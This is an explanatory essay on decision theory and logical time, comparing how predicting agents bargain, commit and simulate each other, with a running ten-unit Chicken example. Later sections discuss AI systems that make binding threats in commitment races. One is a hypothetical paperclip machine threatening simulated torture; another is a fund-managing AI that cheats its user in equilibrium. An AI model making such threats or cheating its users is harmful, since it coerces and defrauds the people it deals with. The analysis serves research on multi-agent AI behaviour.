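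The market must also price statements about its own prices. Consider a statement that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. At 40 cents it is true, so traders should buy, and at 60 cents it is false, so they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, the market might not settle at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with price, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. An agent that read a prediction of itself and did the opposite would pose the same problem, and a predictor that can give only probabilities can address it in the same way.

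Logical induction merges the two dimensions because a logical inductor gradually learns to trust stronger logics. An inductor that starts from ordinary arithmetic can't prove that the much stronger axioms of set theory are consistent. But if they are, it eventually gives a probability close to 1 that no contradiction will turn up in proofs of any given finite length, even an enormous one. Demski concludes that a logical inductor eventually predicts what stronger logics would predict, so computing for longer is more or less equivalent to having a stronger logic.

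Early reasoners can predict later ones. A logical inductor that has run for only a short time can use data on what similar agents did in similar situations. If a later agent with far more computing power has settled into a reliable pattern, the inductor can forecast its decision well. Two agents can therefore predict each other accurately without either simulating the other.

These forecasts can be wrong, though, because an early predictor hasn't run the computation in full, which is the only way to be certain of its output. Demski argues that this breaks the loop, because the later agent's actual decision always adds a little information that the prediction didn't contain. If a predictor relies on a stronger logic, its extra axioms might also contradict one another.

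The errors may be large at first. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, a logical inductor would still satisfy the definition if all its beliefs on day 23 were replaced with nonsense. The guarantees concern what happens eventually, with poor bounds on how long it takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical.

### Why a single game becomes a repeated one

An agent facing a new decision can learn from similar decisions that are small enough for it to work through, including a version of the same game in which both players have less time to think. Demski infers that in logical time every game is a repeated game, even if the players meet only once. The earlier rounds are computations, and the players can respond to them as they would to rounds they had actually played.

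In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Demski thinks that agents who are aware of logical time could use this strategy in a single game. Let A(*n*) and B(*n*) be the versions of agents A and B that have *n* units of time to think. A(0) and B(0) cooperate. After that, A(*n*) copies B(*n* − 1), and B(*n*) copies A(*n* − 1). A(1) and B(1) therefore cooperate because A(0) and B(0) did, and so on up to any *n*. There is no infinite regress because each version looks only at one that has less time to think.

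If B defects at every level, A defects at every level above 0. But if both players know that the real game takes place at level 100, B could cooperate up to level 99 and defect at level 100, where A would still be copying B(99). If A expects this, it has a reason to defect at level 100 too. Then neither has anything to lose by defecting at level 99, and the same reasoning applies to every level below. Ordinary repeated games with a known last round have the same problem. So the imagined rounds support cooperation only if the players can't treat one level as the last, or don't reason this way.

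*Logical Line-Of-Sight Makes Games Sequential or Loopy* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) develops a related idea for open-source games, in which an agent's behaviour in one situation can depend on how agents behave in others. This allows more strategies but makes the outcome harder to predict, as the *folk theorem* of game theory shows.

The theorem concerns players who repeat a game indefinitely and care enough about future rounds. Each player has a minimum average payoff that the others can't push it below. Any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce is possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than its minimum. In the ten-unit game, the minimum is 2, because A can always get at least 2 by waiting, and B can stop A from getting more by always committing.

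So one equilibrium of the repeated game gives A an average of 7.9 units and B an average of 2.1, another does the reverse, and there are infinitely many in between. Some equilibria are wasteful. In one, the agents follow a schedule in which they clash in 58% of rounds and split evenly in the other 42%, so each averages 2.1. If either departs from the schedule, the other commits in every later round, which limits the one that departed to at most 2 per round. The game has three equilibria when played once, and repetition adds infinitely many more, so it doesn't help the agents choose among them.

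Demski links the difficulty to an observation by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham and colleagues that learning is hard to separate from teaching when several agents learn at once. Tit-for-tat, for example, responds to the other player's moves but also gives that player a reason to cooperate. An agent has to improve its own score and shape what the other learns, and Demski thinks it is hard even to say what doing both well would mean.

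In a comment on the post, migueltorrescosta suggested separating the two by letting agents learn how often each move occurs but not letting their strategies refer to earlier rounds. Demski replied that the learning method itself could still teach the other player. In Chicken, for instance, it could check whether driving straight causes the other player to learn to swerve and, if so, always drive straight.

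Repeating a whole series of games to learn how best to play the series doesn't seem to help, because it only makes a longer series. Demski considered making the other player forget each series before the next. He thought this made little sense if the first player kept its own memories, and if it lost them too, it couldn't learn. Another commenter, JenniferRM, proposed imagining many pairs of players with different naive starting beliefs, playing out the series for each pair, and adopting whichever starting beliefs did best. Someone who adopts tit-for-tat because it tends to win tournaments does something similar. JenniferRM didn't claim the method was close to optimal.

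### What learning agents do in practice

*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* proves, with caveats, that agents of similar strength that reason by logical induction converge to correlated equilibria when they play each other repeatedly. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a shared signal or pattern, such as a traffic light at a crossroads, recommends a move to each player, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it.

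The post describes how a pattern like this might arise in Chicken. Suppose that, through an accident of their early beliefs, one player tends to drive straight on even-numbered days and the other on odd-numbered days. Each learns to swerve on the other's days. If one tries driving straight on the other's day, it crashes, which reinforces the habit. In the ten-unit game, the same pattern would give each agent 8 one day and 2 the next, for an average of 5 with no clashes. The post shows how a division could rest only on an early superstition, though it doesn't prove that the habit would last.

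The result holds only if neither player believes that its own move affects the probability of the other's. This condition fails if one player is strong enough to simulate the other. The post describes a game in which a weaker player wants to choose the opposite side of a coin from a stronger one. The stronger player foresees every choice except for rare experiments, so the weaker player can almost never win. The weaker player ends up choosing heads nearly every time, because it still gets a small payoff when both choose heads, but this isn't a correlated equilibrium. The convergence result therefore doesn't cover a contest between agents at very different points in logical time.

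Demski also objects that the agents in this work learn from many similar games but consider only the payoff from the present decision in each one. He thinks this leads to worse outcomes even for that decision, because the agents ignore how their choices shape what others learn.

Agents that maximise only their present payoff can still sometimes cooperate. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) study agents that learn from a series of decisions by testing hypotheses. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it, and may reject it only if the tests show that the rewards fall short of those promised. The agent never estimates the reward it would have received from an option it did not choose.

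In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that two such agents usually cooperate and get 2 each. A hypothesis recommends defecting, with a promised payoff of 3. If both agents happen to test it in the same rounds, both defect and get 1, so each test yields 2 less than promised. Both can then reject the hypothesis and keep cooperating. With other patterns of testing, they could learn to defect instead.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these agents, showing that they can converge arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself by sticking to one option. In the ten-unit game that guarantee is again 2. Oesterheld and colleagues stress that their theorem is unrelated to the folk theorems for repeated games, because their agents don't care about future rounds and so have no reason to punish or reward each other. Two quite different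 arguments therefore lead to the same wide range of outcomes, which includes almost every division of the ten units.

### Do the agents share one ordering?

When one program runs another, it is clear which is later. But agents that predict each other in outline may disagree about whose decision comes first. In Demski's first toy model, the order depends on the lengths of proofs, which vary with the logical system. If A and B use different systems, each might find that its own decision has the shorter proof. Each would then regard its own decision as earlier and expect the other to adapt.

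The commenter dranorter raised this problem using the hitchhiker. Suppose Ekman has already noticed that you are lying about paying him, and you want a second chance. Repeating the promise won't help, because you are the same person who lied a moment ago. You would need to show him that you have since learned what happens to people who don't intend to pay, and that more thinking during the drive won't change your mind again. In dranorter's terms, you want to show that you are already in the logical future of your decision to pay, even though you haven't made that decision yet by the clock.

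This might be easy if you and Ekman had the same imaginary history in mind. You could mention a detail of it, as you might to prove that you remember a real event. But dranorter pointed out that agents may be unable to agree on a shared history, or may have no incentive to. In a bargain they may well prefer different ones, since a history in which A has always held firm favours A.

It can also be unclear where a single agent stands in the ordering. In another comment, dranorter suggested that an agent could compute exactly what its opponent will do and then refuse to look at parts of the result. If the agent's decision doesn't depend on those parts, it still seems to be earlier than them, even though they are stored in its memory. To tell where the agent stands, an outsider would have to know how it uses information as well as what it has computed.

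The underlying difficulty is saying when one logical fact depends on another. Suppose A's program outputs a demand for 8. To tell whether B's response depends on this, we have to ask what B would have done if the same program had output 5. But the program can't output 5 without being a different program, so we are asking what would follow from a contradiction, and in standard logic everything does. People often give sensible answers to such questions, and Garrabrant and colleagues list this ability among those they would want in a good reasoner. They describe the extent to which logical induction provides it as "interesting but unclear".

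A theory of logical counterfactuals would describe what would have been different if some logical fact had been otherwise. Demski accepts that logical time adds nothing formal to such a theory, since it is only a way of picturing what the theory would describe. When the commenter Gordon Seidoh Worley suggested calling it "functional" time, Demski preferred to keep "logical" because it brings out the paradox that logical truths are timeless, yet anyone who proves them has to prove some before others.

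## How can an agent gain by being predicted?

A program can come earlier in logical time than another because it is too crude to model anything, and in the ten-unit game this can be an advantage. Suppose A's whole program is one line that outputs a demand for 8, and B is a best-responder with unlimited computing power. B runs A's program, sees the demand and demands the remaining 2. A gets the larger share without predicting B or having any information about it.

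B predicted A correctly, and no other response to a demand for 8 would have earned it more. B's weakness is that it would have accommodated other demands too. A's programmer could have had 5 by demanding 5 or 9 by demanding 9, so a programmer who knows that B is a best-responder has a strong incentive to demand a large share.

A succeeds only if its demand is fixed, B models the demand, and B adapts to it. If A's program had a second line that lowered the demand whenever B held out, B would find that line and hold out for 8, and A would end up with 2. If B never looked at A's program and demanded 5 out of habit, the demands would add up to 13 and there would be no deal. The same would happen if B saw the demand for 8 and asked for 5 anyway.

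### Agent Simulates Predictor

A variant of Newcomb's problem raises a similar difficulty. In the original problem, an agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is accurate, agents that take only the closed box get $1,000,000 and agents that take both get $1,000.

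The predictor is usually much more powerful than the agent, but in Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant associated with the philosopher Gary Drescher, the agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's program and find out what is in the closed box. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can't run the agent's program, but it only needs to recognize that the agent will treat the prediction as a settled fact, so it leaves the closed box empty. An agent that couldn't run the predictor and took only the closed box would have received $999,000 more.

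Running the predictor's program has the same effect as making the closed box transparent. An agent could still take only that box after seeing the money in both, and a predictor that foresaw this would fill it. So the extra computing power hurts the agent only because the agent best-responds to what it learns.

In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the LessWrong user orthonormal formalizes the problem using a model he credits to Vladimir Slepnev. The agent and the predictor both search for proofs. One uses ordinary arithmetic, and the other uses set theory, which is strong enough to prove that everything arithmetic proves is true. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

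Suppose the predictor uses set theory but checks only proofs up to a certain length, while the agent can search every proof in arithmetic. The predictor's search is finite, so the agent can trace it step by step in arithmetic. If the predictor filled the closed box, the agent can prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, so it takes both. If the predictor left the box empty, the best outcome the agent can prove is $1,000 from taking both, so it still takes both. The predictor can quickly prove that the agent will take both boxes in either case, so it leaves the box empty.

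Now suppose the agent and the predictor exchange logics. The agent searches proofs in set theory up to a limited length, and the predictor searches every proof in arithmetic. The agent can then prove that it will take one box if and only if arithmetic proves that it will. The predictor fills the box exactly when arithmetic proves that the agent will take one box, so the agent has a proof that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. If set theory is consistent, the agent won't find a proof that anything leads to more, so it takes one box and gets the money.

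The agent that fails has more computing power than its predictor, but its axioms are too weak to show that the predictor's logic is reliable. Demski's hitchhiker had the same problem with a driver who used a stronger logic. A commenter on orthonormal's post allowed that taking both boxes might be right for an agent that can't trust its predictor, but found it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box would yield nothing and never proves that it would yield $1,000,000.

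### A proof-searching program plays Chicken

Benson-Tilsen also credits Slepnev with a precise model of UDT, in which an agent searches for proofs that a given action leads to a given payoff. A commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* worked out how such an agent would play Chicken.

The program tries to prove guarantees of the form "if I take this action, I get at least *u*", and takes the action with the largest guarantee it can prove. In the ten-unit game, waiting always guarantees 2. Committing guarantees 8 if the program can prove that its counterpart will then wait, and otherwise guarantees nothing. The program therefore commits if it finds such a proof and otherwise waits. The table applies the commenter's results to the ten-unit game, with the program's share first.

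| Counterpart | The program | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Always commits | Waits | 2, 8 |
| Waits, unless its opponent would yield to something that always commits | Waits | 2, 8 |
| A copy of the program | Waits | 5, 5 |
| Waits if its opponent commits | Commits | 8, 2 |
| Waits if it can prove that its opponent commits | Commits | 8, 2 |

The program takes 8 from counterparts that adapt to it and yields to those that don't. The counterpart in the second row is more sophisticated than one that always commits. It works out that the program would yield to a completely stubborn opponent, so it commits. As the commenter noted, this requires the counterpart to separate the program from its surroundings and predict how the program would behave in a different game.

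Another commenter asked readers to imagine playing against this program themselves. It has vastly more computing power than you, and its proofs can include a simulation of your reasoning. The commenter wouldn't swerve, because if you drive straight on, the program will discover this, find that swerving is its best option, and swerve. You can be confident of this because it is so much better at predicting you than you are at simulating it. Driving straight on would be more dangerous against a program too weak to predict you.

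The first commenter replied that this confidence depends on the program's proof system being consistent. If it were inconsistent, the program might "prove" that you were about to swerve and then drive straight into you. The program can't rule this out, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. You, however, can assume it. You would then be better at predicting the program than it is at predicting itself, despite having far less computing power. The predictor that defeated orthonormal's agent also had less computing power but stronger axioms.

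A program that always commits doesn't reason, so it needs no such assumption. It wins against the proof-searching program but gets nothing against a copy of itself.

### Crashing into an opponent that chose to be stubborn

The commenter who proposed the program had started from the claim that thinking more can't make an agent exploitable. It makes sense to swerve for an ordinary madman, but a clever driver who predicts this could turn himself into a madman to take advantage of you. If you would crash into a driver who became mad for that reason, he foresees the crash and stays sane. The commenter described this as a way to "retroactively erase the situation".

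Suppose that in the ten-unit game, B predicts how A would respond to a fixed demand for 8. B makes the demand if A would yield, and otherwise waits. A gets 2 if its policy is to yield, but 5 if its policy is to clash. As with Alice's threat against Bob, A never has to carry out the clash if B predicts its policy correctly.

Some counterparts may have been stubborn from the start, without predicting anything. If a fraction *r* of A's counterparts are like this and A can't tell them apart from the calculating ones, always clashing earns A an average of 5(1 − *r*), while always yielding still earns 2. Clashing is better as long as *r* is below 0.6. If A can tell them apart, it can yield to the simply stubborn ones and clash with the rest, but then every calculating counterpart has a reason to hide its past.

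Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which a policy of refusing blackmail works perfectly. A researcher has the program of a wealthy trading agent and can predict what the agent will do. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day, but will release it only if almost certain that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an agent that follows causal decision theory pays. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus. If the agent were known to refuse, the researcher would not release it.

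In a harder version, the researcher has a copy of the agent's original program, and the agent has one chance to modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. Modifying itself to refuse all such demands would protect the agent, because the researcher could work out from the old program that the agent would make this change. An agent that follows causal decision theory doesn't modify itself, because it reasons that nothing it does now can affect what the researcher concludes from a copy that already exists. If it is sure that the copy wouldn't modify itself, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the modification, since once the virus was out, refusing the demand would cost it $50 million more than meeting it. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory on which the agent treats the copy's decision and its own as one decision.

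The proof-searching program also avoids crashing into the clever driver. Once it has proved that B commits, it can prove that committing would get it 0 and waiting would get it 2, so it waits. It does so regardless of how B came to be stubborn, and even though B would have waited if the program had been different. To crash, the program would have to set aside its proof that B commits, and choose a policy as if B's decision were still open and depended on its own.

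This is *logical updatelessness*, being updateless about logical facts as well as observations. An updateless agent that pays Omega sets aside how it saw the coin land, whereas A would have to set aside a theorem it proved about B's program. To do that, A needs beliefs from before it proved the theorem, and these must include a sensible account of what B would have done if A's program had responded differently. The second commenter said that UDT doesn't do this and that nobody knows how to do it in general.

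Demski is unsure whether agents should be updateless about logical facts at all. He writes that the idea doesn't seem to make sense for them, but he still thinks agents should be updateless about things like coin tosses, and he is uncomfortable treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently.

The first commenter wasn't convinced that anything more was needed, and asked for a strategy that beats the program without assuming that its proof system is consistent or testing it in other games. The second commenter raised a different disadvantage of thinking longer. An agent that thinks more may become too hard to predict, even if nobody can exploit it. It could then miss chances to cooperate with others or exploit them, because both depend on someone else being able to predict what it will do.

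### Refusing to look

If B loses by modelling A's demand, B could choose its own demand before modelling A. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025 (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), makes this argument through a story. People in a prosperous future simulate alternative histories and, in one of them, find a machine that wants only to make paperclips. The machine knows that someone may be simulating it, and it threatens to simulate them in return and torture them unless they make paperclips too. They check its code and confirm that the threat is sincere. The machine would have gained nothing by threatening them if they had bound themselves to resist all threats before running the simulation.

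According to the post, agents therefore don't need to rush their commitments. They can consider their demands for as long as they like, provided they finish before they read anyone else's commitment and before they have used so much computation that nobody else can simulate them and read theirs.

However, refusing to look is itself a commitment. If B settles on a demand without considering A's, B's demand is as fixed as the one in A's one-line program, and A is left to adapt. If A has also refused to look, neither adapts, and their demands may clash. B avoids yielding only by acting as a hardline agent does, though perhaps with a more modest demand.

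B's refusal to look also deters A only if A predicts it. Suppose A would demand 8 from a B that looks, leaving B with 2, but B demands 5 without looking. If A predicts this and lowers its demand, B gets 5. If A fixed its demand at 8 without thinking about B, B gets 0. Similarly, Schelling's bargainer who couldn't receive letters gained only because the other party knew that letters wouldn't reach him.

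An agent may also find it hard not to look. Ekman could predict the hitchhiker without simulating him, and an agent that knows roughly how others reason might form an accurate idea of their demands without meaning to. The post's author came to see this as the main risk and gave the method a 75% chance of working, but three days later announced a "potentially fatal flaw".

The flaw concerns agents that have fixed a demand and can no longer respond to anything, called "rocks with ultimatums" in the discussion. B could commit to a fair demand without looking, but add an exception that B will yield if A became a rock without knowing about the exception. This gets B 2 units instead of none, and it can't tempt anyone to become a rock, because it doesn't cover agents that knew about it. But if enough agents reason this way, those that become rocks without thinking ahead will do best, so the commitment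 race returns.

A commenter argued that B should refuse anyway, as a response to the earlier decision to become a rock, even though only the rock remains. If most rocks are former bargainers that have hidden their origins, other agents will learn this, suspect every rock, and refuse them all, so the trick will stop working. This extends the argument for crashing into the formerly clever driver to opponents whose history A can't check.

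The post's author accepted that this might be the better account, but objected that B's refusal can discourage an agent from hardening itself only if that agent somehow takes the refusal into account, and the agent may be much too simple to simulate B. The author suggested that a complex mind might decide using simpler algorithms, some of which a simpler mind could imagine. After the exchange, the author was less certain that commitment races end fairly.

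### When looking has a price

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) treat the decision to simulate another player as a move in the game. The simulator can give up *c* of its payoff to learn exactly what the other player will do, and then best-responds. The other player either can't tell whether it has been simulated or can't react to it.

In the paper's main example, both players gain when one can simulate the other. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If Bobble is honest, they make $50,000 and split it. If not, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects to be cheated and walks away, so neither gains anything. Bobble then shares enough of its source code that Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the system and find out what it will do.

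The game now has an equilibrium in which Bobble cheats 7% of the time and Alice simulates Bobble five times out of six, otherwise trusting blindly. If she simulated every time, Bobble would never cheat, and she would be wasting her $7,000. If she simulated less than five times out of six, Bobble would gain more by cheating. On average Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. If simulation becomes slightly cheaper, Bobble cheats less, but Alice simulates just as often, because her rate of checking has to keep Bobble indifferent between cheating and not cheating, and Bobble doesn't bear the cost.

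Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result for games in which the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who might be simulated. In other games, simulation can harm either player or both, and it never helps the simulated player when one side's gain is the other's loss. In another of their examples, two founders would run a successful business together, but one has to protect the profits with a password. If the other could easily simulate the choice of password, the business would never start.

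In the game most directly relevant to commitment, the simulator loses. A chooses Up or Down, B chooses Left or Right, and the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B: Left | B: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A: Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for B whatever A does, so A expects Left and chooses Down. A gets 2 and B gets 1. If A can simulate B for free, and B expects it to, then B knows that A will respond to Left with Down, which gives B 1, and to Right with Up, which gives B 2. B therefore chooses Right, and A's payoff falls from 2 to 1. The original equilibrium still exists when simulation is free, but it disappears if someone pays A even a small amount to simulate, because A then always simulates.

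With such a subsidy, simulation gives the simulated player the full advantage of moving first. In the ten-unit game, B would commit to 8 and A would get 2. The equilibria in which A commits and B waits, and in which both randomise, would disappear. Kovařík and colleagues point out that in games like Chicken this can be bad, neutral or good for the simulator, depending on which equilibrium the players would otherwise reach. With the ten-unit payoffs it is never good, since A gets 8, 2 or an average of 3.2 in the three original equilibria and always gets 2 with the subsidy.

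The result changes if simulating B reduces A's payoff, say by 0.1 units. The equilibrium in which A commits and B waits remains, since A gains nothing by simulating a choice it already knows. There is also a new equilibrium in which A commits outright three quarters of the time and simulates the rest of the time, while B commits only 5% of the time. On average, A gets 7.6 units and B gets 2. B rarely commits because A usually commits without simulating, and the two would clash. So A loses its advantage when B can count on being simulated, not simply because A can simulate B.

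These results assume that a simulator always best-responds to what it learns, which Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. This assumption rules out an A that simulates B, finds a demand for 8, and refuses it. The results also assume that only one player can simulate and that the simulation is perfectly accurate, down to the result of any randomising. In practice, B could show A one program and run another.

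### Seeing the first move imperfectly

The economist Kyle Bagwell studied the effect of small errors long before this, in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995). He concluded that if the players don't randomise, even a tiny chance that the second player misreads the first move eliminates the advantage of moving first.

The Left and Right game shows why. Suppose B moves first and A sees the wrong move 1% of the time. If A is sure that B always chooses Right, then on seeing Left it should conclude that it has misread the move, and choose Up as usual. But B could then switch to Left and get 3 instead of 2, so A can't be sure that B always chooses Right. In the only equilibrium without randomising, B chooses Left, A chooses Down, and B gets 1, which is the outcome the players would reach if A saw nothing at all.

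Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the conclusion depends on excluding randomised strategies. Suppose B chooses Left about 0.5% of the time. When A sees Left, it can no longer dismiss this as an error, and it responds with Down about 51% of the time, just enough to stop B from choosing Left more often. B averages about 1.99 and A about 0.995, nearly the same as if A saw every move correctly. Van Damme and Hurkens showed that when errors are rare, at least one equilibrium is always close to the perfect-observation outcome, and they gave a theory of equilibrium selection under which players choose it.

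In the ten-unit game, the outcome in which B commits and A yields is still an equilibrium when A's observations can be wrong, since it is one even if A sees nothing. But the possibility of error also restores the opposite equilibrium, in which A demands 8 and B takes 2. Suppose A is certain that B will wait. If A then sees what looks like a commitment to 8, it assumes the observation is wrong and demands 8 itself. B would get nothing by committing, so it waits and takes 2, which makes A's belief correct. If A could see B's commitment without any chance of error, it would have no reason to ignore it.

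## Why would an updateless agent commit before modelling its counterparts?

An agent that could model its counterpart in detail would need a reason to commit without doing so, unlike a one-line program that demands 8, which can only ignore its counterpart. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that many agents would have such a reason, because they can gain more by committing early than by committing wisely.

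Kokotajlo's argument concerns what he calls consequentialists, agents that choose their actions entirely by the expected consequences. They don't care how their present options came about, even if someone arranged those options to exploit them. In Kokotajlo's terms, such an agent is both a bully and a coward. It will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and it will itself give in to a credible threat. Concern for its reputation can stop it from giving in when that would invite more threats later, but Kokotajlo thinks this protection fails when the stakes are high enough.

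When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other. Kokotajlo stresses that "first" doesn't refer to clock time. Each agent learns about the other as it thinks, and gives way only to the commitments it has learned about so far. So agent A has a reason to fix its demand before it finds out what agent B will do, and hopes B will find out about that demand before fixing its own.

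### Many commitments at once

An agent that foresees this has a strong incentive to make itself updateless, which Kokotajlo compares to making "a bunch of commitments all at once". Schelling's buyer made a bet that affected the price of one house, whereas an updateless agent's policy covers every situation its prior can describe. Once A becomes updateless, its prior settles what it will demand from B, what it will do if B demands 8 or 9, whether it will pay Omega, and how it will respond to threats nobody has made yet. A may not have worked out any of these answers, but they all depend on what it believed when it became updateless.

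This makes the timing important. Suppose A becomes updateless after learning that B has fixed a demand for 8. A's prior includes that demand, so its best policy is to take 2. If A becomes updateless before learning anything about B, its prior leaves B's behaviour open, and a policy of demanding 8 may look better. Kokotajlo wrote in a later comment that updateless agents are cowards too, because they give in to any demand that was already fixed according to the beliefs they started from. They resist only demands they learn about later, so each has a reason to fix its beliefs early.

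A real agent can't foresee everything that follows from what it knows, so it has to decide how long to think about game theory, and about what various programs will output, before it commits. Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining makes this decision harder because many other agents may be predicting the agent's thoughts and acting on their predictions. An undecided negotiator can ordinarily pretend to have committed, but an agent whose counterparts can read its program can't bluff, so it has to either commit or let them see that it hasn't.

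Brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human societies, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt that this should reassure us about future AI systems. A program can bind itself by altering its own code, whereas people can rarely make a lifelong commitment at will. An AI system's commitments may also be easier for others to believe, and some systems may be hard to retaliate against. Reputation may matter less to an agent that doesn't expect to live among other powerful agents. People also do make brutal threats, especially where there is no government to stop them.

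### Demanding 8 without looking

In the ten-unit game, suppose A hasn't examined B yet. A thinks B will best-respond to A's policy with probability *r*. Otherwise, B is already committed to demanding 8, whatever A does. The table shows what A gets from three policies.

| A's policy | B best-responds | B is fixed on 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 8 without looking | 8 | 0 | 8*r* |
| Look, and yield if B demands 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
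| Look, and refuse if B demands 8 | 5 | 0 | 5*r* |

A best-responder demands 8 only if A would yield, just as the clever driver becomes a madman only if it benefits him. If A would refuse, the two split evenly, and A still gets less than it could have had by demanding 8 itself.

Demanding 8 without looking is better than yielding when 8*r* > 2, or *r* > 1/4. A might therefore commit even if it thinks B is probably fixed already. With *r* = 0.3, A expects a clash 70% of the time, but committing still averages 2.4 units, compared with 2 for yielding. In the original ten-unit game, committing stopped being worthwhile once the other agent's chance of committing passed 0.6. Here the limit is 0.75, because A expects a best-responder to exploit its willingness to yield instead of splitting evenly.

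The limit also depends on the size of the demands. If both agents would demand *d* instead of 8, committing without looking is worth *dr* and yielding is worth 10 − *d*, so committing is better when

*r* > (10 − *d*)/*d*.

For a demand of 6, *r* has to be above two thirds, but for a demand of 9 it only has to be above one ninth.

If B has the same beliefs about A, it commits too. Both then get nothing, although each chose the policy with the best average payoff by its own estimate. The estimates were wrong because each agent treated the other as a possible best-responder when the other was making the same calculation. If A had known this, it would have set *r* to 0 and yielded. But each agent would gain if the other reasoned that way, so recognizing the danger doesn't tell them which one should yield.

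A better policy than any in the table would be to look at B and yield only if B would have demanded 8 anyway. If B demanded 8 only because it expected A to yield, A would demand 8 too. A best-responder would predict this and take 2. This policy gives A an average of 8*r* + 2(1 − *r*), or 2 + 6*r*. With *r* = 0.5, that is 5 units, versus 4 for demanding 8 without looking. To follow this policy, A has to learn about B without letting B take advantage of A's learning.

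### The option of moving first

Demski writes in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, under the heading "What UDT Wants", that an updateless agent tries not to look at any information until it has worked out the best way to use it. The agent wants to understand how other agents' policies come about, so that it can choose a policy that influences them as much as possible in its favour, rather than take their policies as given and react to them.

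Demski says that such an agent wants the *option* of moving first in every game, correcting his initial claim that it wants to move first. Moving first can be a disadvantage, as in rock-paper-scissors, where it is better to choose after learning the other player's choice. But an agent that decides early can decide to wait, so having the chance to decide early seems to do it no harm.

Committing first works well against agents that update on what they learn. Game theorists usually assume that players can work out each other's strategies. Under this assumption, an updating agent has to choose its best response to whatever policy the updateless agent has chosen. The updateless agent can bully the updating agent, or commit to ignoring bullies so that others have no reason to bully it. In Demski's terms, the updateless agent decides "before" the updating agent in logical time.

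Two updateless agents have to decide at the same time. Demski compares this to both agents writing their decisions on slips of paper without peeking, which he considers a bad way to coordinate. Other kinds of agents may also have to choose at the same time, but they can use their experience of how similar agents have behaved.

Each agent wants to know how the other's policy depends on its own, such as which of its possible demands would make the other yield. But finding this out is a form of learning, so each agent first has to decide how it will use what it finds. The other agent may be trying to predict that decision too, which gives each a reason to make it even earlier. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

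The race also makes A's decision more complicated and leaves less time to make it. If A can make either of two demands, it has two actions to compare. But if it might learn any one of ten things about B, a policy has to specify a demand for each, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. If B has the same number of policies and A wants a rule for responding to each one, A has 2¹⁰²⁴ rules to choose from, a number with 309 digits. Yet to come earlier in logical time, A has to choose quickly, and in a way simple enough for B to predict.

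Demski connects this to theories of justice in which people choose principles behind a *veil of ignorance*, before they know their own place in society. An updateless agent coordinates with its possible future selves in much the same way. They all share its prior, so they agree on which policy is best.

Two separate agents may not share a prior. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B best-responds, and B thinks there is only a 10% chance that A does. A then demands 8 and B yields, so they avoid a clash. If B's estimate had also been 50%, they would have clashed. Economists often assume that players start from the same prior, and Demski thinks this is a good approximation for people because they have all learned about the same world. Agents that deliberately set aside what they have learned no longer have this reason to share a prior.

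### How long to think before choosing

Once A has an estimate of *r*, it can use the 1/4 threshold to decide when to commit, but the threshold doesn't determine how long A should spend on the estimate. This is a problem for UDT 1.1, which compares policies using the agent's prior but doesn't specify how much thinking should go into that comparison.

A later version, UDT 2, lets the agent decide how much time to spend looking for the best policy. It also represents policies as programs instead of mappings from inputs to outputs. In *policy selection*, which Demski discussed in 2017, the agent gets a short, fixed time to choose a policy and thinks longer only afterwards. But as Demski notes, the policy it chooses can be to think longer before settling on a strategy, so the two proposals aren't very different.

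Suppose A has to choose a policy after 100 steps of thought. One policy is to demand 8 immediately. Another is to think for a million more steps, then do whatever looks best. A can choose the second policy without knowing what A will conclude, but has to compare the two using beliefs formed in the first 100 steps.

Suppose that, under those beliefs, *r* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which kinds of agents are common. The average is 0.5, so demanding 8 at once is worth 4. Suppose also that A can learn which value is right by studying agents in general, without making itself easier to exploit. If *r* is 0.9, A demands 8 and averages 7.2. If *r* is 0.1, A yields and gets 2. Thinking longer is therefore worth 4.6 on average, compared with 4 for demanding 8 at once, so A should think longer.

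Now suppose A's first impression is that *r* is 0.9. It sees no benefit in thinking longer, because it expects to demand 8 either way. If the true value is 0.1, A averages 0.8 units instead of the 2 it could have had by yielding.

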